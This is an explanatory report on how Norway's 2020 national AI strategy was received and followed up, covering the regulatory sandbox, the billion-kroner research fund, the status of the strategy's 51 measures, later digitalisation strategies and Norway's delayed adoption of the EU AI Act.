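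Autonomy is a theme of the strategy. The ministry noted that AI can make decisions and act without human involvement, and asked who is responsible for the consequences and how to limit this autonomy. It had in mind things like driverless vehicles, ships and surgical robots. Loss of control over advanced AI, where people can no longer correct a system or shut it down, is not a theme, and the ministry did not discuss a system that works against its operators. Astrup's question about autonomous systems that cause harm comes closest. The omission is consistent with the ministry's view that AGI was distant. The research ethics committee NENT had also warned the ministry in 2019 against moral panic about superintelligence.

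The ministry's warning that early regulation can hold back innovation or disrupt the market also reflects the period when it was written. Waiting is risky too, because many people and companies may already depend on the technology by the time the harm is obvious. The Conservatives conceded part of this in 2023, when they wrote that some problems appear only after a system is in use or operates at a larger scale.

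The ministry did not oppose AI legislation in principle, and Norway planned to take part in the EU's work on it. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the rules have applied in stages since February 2025. In a reply published by the Norwegian parliament, the government said it planned to bring the rules into force in Norway during 2026. The Act partly avoids the problem the ministry described, because many of its requirements depend on what people use AI for, such as recruitment or policing, and not on the technology alone.

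### The 2023 proposals

In late 2023 Astrup, by then an opposition member of parliament, put forward 20 proposals on AI with five other Conservatives, Linda Hofstad Helleland, Anne Kristine Linnestad, Margret Hagerup, Sveinung Stensland and Svein Harberg. The proposals appear in *Innst. 228 S (2023–2024)*, the report of the Stortinget committee that considered them. Many match those in *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens*, whose foreword Helleland signed with Paul Chaffey, the head of the party's expert group on AI. Astrup therefore supported the proposals but may not have written them.

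One of them revisits the government's 2020 promise to review laws that hamper the use of AI. The six Conservatives now wanted a review of laws that are unclear when applied to AI, with particular attention to transparency, legal protection, privacy and consumer rights. The emphasis had moved from removing obstacles towards protecting people, although clearer laws could do both.

They also proposed an independent AI council to follow developments, advise on questions of principle and give guidance on responsible use. Abelia and the lawyers' association had asked for something similar in 2019, but the strategy promised only an advisory body for data protection. The party suggested in *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens* that the council could eventually become a supervisory authority for algorithms, with powers set out in law.

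Another proposal was for the government to study ways of approving AI systems that could be of great benefit but whose errors could have very serious consequences. This goes well beyond the "cautious testing" in Astrup's foreword, because developers might need permission before putting such a system into use. On the committee, which did not include Astrup, members from the Conservatives, the Socialist Left and the further-left Red party compared the idea to the approval of medicines. They said that a medicine's side effects are studied before it reaches the market, and that its maker's liability is limited once it is approved. They thought self-driving vehicles might be a natural place to start.

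Such a system would help with the question of responsibility that Astrup left open in 2020. Unlike a medicine, though, software keeps changing after approval as developers update it, so the authorities would have to decide which changes require a new test.

Tekna (2024) supported all 20 proposals, but the committee did not. Only its Conservative members backed the AI council. The Socialist Left and Red considered it unnecessary because the Norwegian Board of Technology already existed, but Red joined the Conservatives in backing the proposal on approval methods. The governing parties, Labour and the Centre Party, argued that the government's ongoing work already covered the proposals. The digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, responded to the approval proposal by pointing to the coming EU rules.

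The committee recommended rejection on 7 March 2024, and parliament debated the matter eight days later. According to Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2024), the record of debates, Labour's Rune Støstad opened by saying there was no reason to adopt proposals the government was already dealing with, and Linnestad then presented the Conservatives' case. Labour, the Centre Party and the Progress Party, which together held 97 of the 169 seats, had backed none of the 20 proposals in committee, so these had almost no chance of passing.

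## How was the strategy received, and what became of its commitments?

Astrup presented the strategy on 14 January 2020. According to Telenor, he had given people from Equinor, DNB, the oil company Aker BP and other firms a glimpse of it on 10 January, at the meeting where he announced his training challenge.

### First reactions

The Data Protection Authority responded on the day of the launch. It welcomed the emphasis on AI that respects people's privacy and said it was waiting for the government's sandbox proposal, according to MLex's *Norwegian data watchdog welcomes privacy safeguards in national AI strategy* (2020). The authority had a stake in the proposal because it was going to run the sandbox.

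Telenor's chief executive, Sigve Brekke, said the company had long asked for a national strategy and was pleased to get one. He also promoted Telenor's staff training. Every employee had 40 hours a year for courses, and the company had just added *Elements of AI* to its learning portal. Astrup called Telenor an example for others to follow.

Telenor was hardly a neutral judge, since the strategy Brekke praised drew partly on work by one of his own executives. Ieva Martinkenaite, a vice president at Telenor Research, sat on the EU expert group whose seven principles the government adopted. Telenor had also started the AI laboratory at NTNU and presented Astrup with the 2019 declaration on AI at work.

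Dalsmo, the SINTEF director, was less satisfied. In a talk to the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences on 4 March 2020, he called Norway's AI effort too fragmented and too small, and said it would be important to follow up the strategy. He thought it was not enough for Norway to be the best in the world at adopting technology, because its companies also had to become digital leaders in their own markets. SINTEF sells research, so it stood to gain from a larger effort. All three reactions came from parties with direct interests, so they are a poor guide to what the press or the wider public thought.

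### The sandbox in operation

The Data Protection Authority opened its sandbox in the autumn of 2020, at first for two years, and six ministries shared the cost. Paul Chaffey, then a state secretary in Solberg's government, explained the reasoning in a talk that November, arguing that complicated rules and strict penalties can hold back innovation (Chaffey, 2020, *Regulatoriske sandkasser som virkemiddel for innovasjon*).

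The consultancy Agenda Kaupang evaluated the sandbox for the authority in 2023. Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen (2023) explain in *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* that each participant agrees a plan with the authority and then attends three to five workshops over three to six months. The authority's team, which can include lawyers, technologists and social scientists, helps to identify privacy problems and suggests legal or technical solutions. The authority publishes a final report so that others can learn from the project.

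Participants in the sandbox are not exempt from the law and receive no official approval. But the authority told applicants that it did not intend to take corrective action against participants while they took part, a reassurance similar to the one the British regulator offered.

The authority admitted 13 projects in the first four rounds:

| Application deadline | Private applicants | Public applicants | Total | Admitted |
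|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2021 | 14 | 11 | 25 | 4 |
| 15 September 2021 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 4 |
| 25 March 2022 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 1 February 2023 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 22 | 63 | 13 |

Health accounted for 19 of the applications, finance for 11 and welfare for seven. Applications fell by three quarters between the first round and the fourth. The authority attributed the fall to less publicity and, in 2022, to a narrower description of the projects it wanted. The evaluators did not think having few applications was necessarily a problem if others could learn from the projects, but they warned that it would be harder to include organisations ranging from start-ups to large public bodies.

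In the sandbox's first two rounds, many applicants mainly wanted to know whether they had a legal basis for using personal data. The evaluators suspected that some had misunderstood what a sandbox is. The authority still took up the question in at least one project, with Norway's labour and welfare administration. Its report on that project, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), covers legal basis, fairness and explainability.

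Participants rated the benefits of the sandbox very highly and, in the evaluators' view, probably could not have got the same help elsewhere. A law firm could have answered some of the legal questions, but the sandbox also gave participants a critical discussion partner and contact with others in the same position.

Those who did not take part in the sandbox benefited less. The evaluators wanted more technical detail in the final reports, so that developers could apply the lessons to their own systems. They also found that the authority needed more technical expertise and took too long to approve the reports. These weaknesses are significant because only 13 projects had received direct help, and the ministry had justified the sandbox partly by what other firms would learn from it.

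The evaluation is good evidence that participants valued the sandbox, but Stenstadvold and colleagues did not examine whether it was cost-effective. Their findings rest largely on 25 interviews, six of them with project participants, and their list of interviewees has no separate category for the 50 applicants the authority turned away. By then the government had already decided, in its budget for 2023, to make the sandbox permanent and widen it from AI to privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general.

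### The research fund and the charge of failure

The billion-kroner fund for AI research dates from the summer of 2023, when Labour's Jonas Gahr Støre led the government. Morten Irgens, a senior adviser at the university OsloMet, and Christen Krogh, its rector, worried that the government would spend the money within a strategy that had "already failed" (translated). In *Hva vil egentlig regjeringen vil bruke KI-milliarden på*, they applauded any step that would build national expertise, but saw a danger that the government would pay too little attention to taking part in developing AI and underestimate how complex and expensive this is. They also thought the investment did not look focused on AI.

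They had a point about focus. The money is for research on AI, digital security and the effects of digital technology on society, according to the Research Council of Norway's notice *Hard konkurranse om KI-milliarden* (2024). They were probably right about cost as well. A billion kroner over five years is NOK 200 million a year, about half what the council was already spending on AI, robotics and big data in 2019. An expert group that advised the council on the fund thought the billion alone would do only a limited amount to solve the problems.

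Their complaint about taking part in development is harder to judge, because it depends on what a small country should try to do. Dalsmo had made a similar argument in 2020. In *How to best spend one billion on AI* (2023), Andreassen, a professor of innovation, and Ugland, a technology executive at the bank DNB, asked whether researchers should work on developing AI or on how businesses can best profit from it. The government had avoided this choice in the strategy by aiming to lead in both.

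Oddmund Hoel, the minister for research and higher education, later justified the fund in terms closer to the OsloMet view. He said in Digi.no's *KI-milliard skal brukes til forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* that Norway had to invest in AI research to secure national control. The Research Council's *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (2024) reports that the council's board decided to spend up to NOK 850 million on four to six five-year centres. The rest of the fund could go to activities such as research schools and international cooperation.

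Researchers submitted 122 outlines for these few places, and the Research Council of Norway announced the centres in 2025. One of them, the Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI, works on robots and lists defence, which the 2020 strategy had left out, among its applications. OsloMet, Irgens and Krogh's university, is one of the centre's partners and so benefited from the fund.

### What happened to the 51 measures?

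Readers can check Irgens and Krogh's verdict on the strategy against *Status tiltak fra KI-strategi 2020* (2024), a list in which the government gave the status of every measure. The government attached the list to its September 2024 answer to written question 2899 of the 2023–2024 parliamentary session.

| Chapter | Followed up | Under way | Stopped | Not begun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
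| 2. Data, language, law and infrastructure | 16 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 3. Research, education and skills | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4. Innovation | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 5. Trustworthy AI and security | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 31 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 51 |

Given these numbers, "failed" is too harsh. The government had presented all five white papers, and parliament had passed the broadband act. The resource centre for data sharing opened in 2021, and the marketplace for cloud services was running. Norway had also joined the Digital Europe Programme, as Abelia had asked in 2019, and was taking part in EuroHPC. The strategy had only promised to consider taking part in both.

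But "followed up" is a weak test. It means that the government did something about a measure, and does not tell us whether the measure worked or still exists. At least seven of the 31 are doubtful:

- The programme for start-ups and public agencies, called StartOff, opened in January 2021 and closed in 2023.
- The government had promised to continue working with the University of Oslo on clear legal language. That agreement ended on 1 January 2024.
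- NTNU offers *Elements of AI* in Norwegian, but the government gave no results for the training campaign or for Astrup's target of 100,000 people.
- Instead of a research partnership inspired by Sweden's WASP, the government cited a 2024 strategy for raising business investment in research and development.
- It had promised to review laws that hamper the use of AI. A working group instead looked at whether Norway needed more regulation of AI than the EU's AI Act would bring, which is almost the opposite question.
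- For Digital Clearinghouse Norway, it cited the consumer white paper that had announced the forum before the strategy came out, along with parliament's report on that paper.
- As evidence that AI in Norway would build on ethical principles, it cited the 2020 strategy itself, together with later guidance and the coming EU rules.

Without these seven, 24 measures remain, slightly under half of the total. Someone else might count differently, since the cooperation with the university continued for almost four years, for instance, and StartOff did exist.

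The labels can also understate the government's progress. It marked its promise to use health data more actively in testing medicines and medical technology as only under way. But in June 2021 parliament had already changed two health laws to make it easier to use patient information for cooperation, learning and AI, which was meant to tackle one of the obstacles the ministry had described.

The only measure the government stopped was the health analysis platform, a large project meant to give researchers simpler access to health data while strengthening privacy. The government abandoned it because of Schrems II, a 2020 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The government chose instead to rely on existing data and analysis services at three universities and to gather the national health registries in the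 Norwegian Institute of Public Health. This may achieve much of the same purpose, but the platform had been one of the strategy's most concrete commitments in health, a priority field.

The government had not begun work on guidelines for who should own AI that agencies develop together with companies. It said this was because the public sector was still at an early stage with AI. That is a weak reason, because agencies need such guidelines most before they sign their first contracts.

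Chapter 5, which is softly worded, has the lowest share of measures followed up. Chapter 2's firmer promise, a transparency requirement for new public systems, had also made little progress, and more than four years later the government was still considering changes to the Public Administration Act. Three other measures, on further sandboxes, industry standards and the powers of supervisory authorities, were on hold pending the AI Act.

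In the same month, the Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen), who examines the government's work for parliament, published a more critical assessment, *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2024). The Auditor General found that more than half of the state bodies examined had no experience with AI, that coordination was weak, and that the responsible ministry had not driven the work forward as it should have. Yet the ministry had described the strategy in its budget bills for 2021 and 2022 as setting the direction for Norway's work on AI, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 50 S*.

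This supports Irgens and Krogh better than the status list does. The government had wanted Norway to lead in using AI, but most of its own agencies had not started using it. The strategy's lack of deadlines and named ministries probably contributed, but the audit cannot show how much, since some agencies might have been slow under any strategy.

### New strategies

The Støre government included AI in a general digitalisation strategy for 2024 to 2030, *Fremtidens digitale Norge*, instead of replacing the 2020 strategy with a new one for AI alone. By 2030, the government wanted Norway to have a national infrastructure for AI and to lead in its ethical and safe use, and it wanted every state body to use AI in its work. It also wanted Norwegian companies, which were below average at using technologies such as AI and cloud services, to become the best in the Nordic region at using them.

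Unlike Astrup's strategy, this one has numerical targets and an end date, so it will be easier to tell whether the government succeeds. But the target for state bodies is less demanding than it looks. The government took its starting point, that 43 per cent already used AI, from the Auditor General. That figure seems to count every agency outside the majority that had no experience with AI, so it probably includes some that had only tried AI in a project. In the same strategy, the government wrote that only a few agencies had AI systems in practical use. An agency could also meet the target with a single chatbot, even if it helped nobody.

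Two years later, the consultant and commentator Arild Haraldsen (2026) made a similar criticism in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*. He argued that the digitalisation strategy had practically ordered the public sector to use AI, and that AI use was growing without traceable gains. He considered the municipalities the weakest point because few have Oslo's resources. He wanted the new digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, to make an entirely new AI strategy his first task.

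By October 2026 the government had started work on one. Urke (2026) reports in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that it covers both AI and AI safety, and that the government had recently held a meeting to collect input from experts and others in the field. The government also planned to use the input to follow up an international appeal on AI by Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. They had issued it after company leaders, developers and researchers warned that AI could become hard to control, a risk that was not a theme in 2020. Goodwin, the Agder researcher who had contributed to Astrup's strategy, supported a Norwegian initiative for international control.

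### Waiting for the AI Act

Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). The AI Act therefore does not apply in Norway until the EEA countries and the EU agree to include it in the EEA Agreement and Norway passes its own law. The ministry's note on the Act, in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, describes some complications. The European Commission has sole authority to supervise general-purpose AI models, and Norway cannot hand such authority to an EU body without special provisions. Policing and border control fall outside the EEA Agreement. The ministry nevertheless wanted to move quickly, to keep Norwegian rules in line with the EU's and protect access to the European digital market.

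The government sent a draft AI law out for consultation in the summer of 2025 and planned for it to take effect in late summer 2026. In August 2026 Karianne Tung, then digitalisation minister, said the government instead aimed to present a bill in the spring of 2027, and that even this depended on the negotiations with the EU (Digi.no, *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*, 2026).

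The EU has fallen behind schedule too. In the summer of 2026 it gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports. For one large group of these systems, including those used in recruitment, the EU moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (datenrecht.ch, 2026). Norway could still be ready in time for these rules if parliament passes a law soon after receiving the bill.

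Norway is already behind the EU on transparency. Since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes. More than six years earlier, the Norwegian government had adopted the principle that a computer should not pretend to be human, but Norway has no equivalent AI law to back it. Norwegian companies must follow the EU's rules for systems that will be used in the EU. Tung stressed that the delay did not leave AI unregulated, because Norway's data protection, criminal and copyright laws still apply to it.

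Teige (2026) reports in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the government opened a consultation on the EU's changes on 30 October 2026. Micaelsen said the changes would simplify the requirements for businesses and give them more opportunities to test new products. The consultation does not itself change any Norwegian rules.
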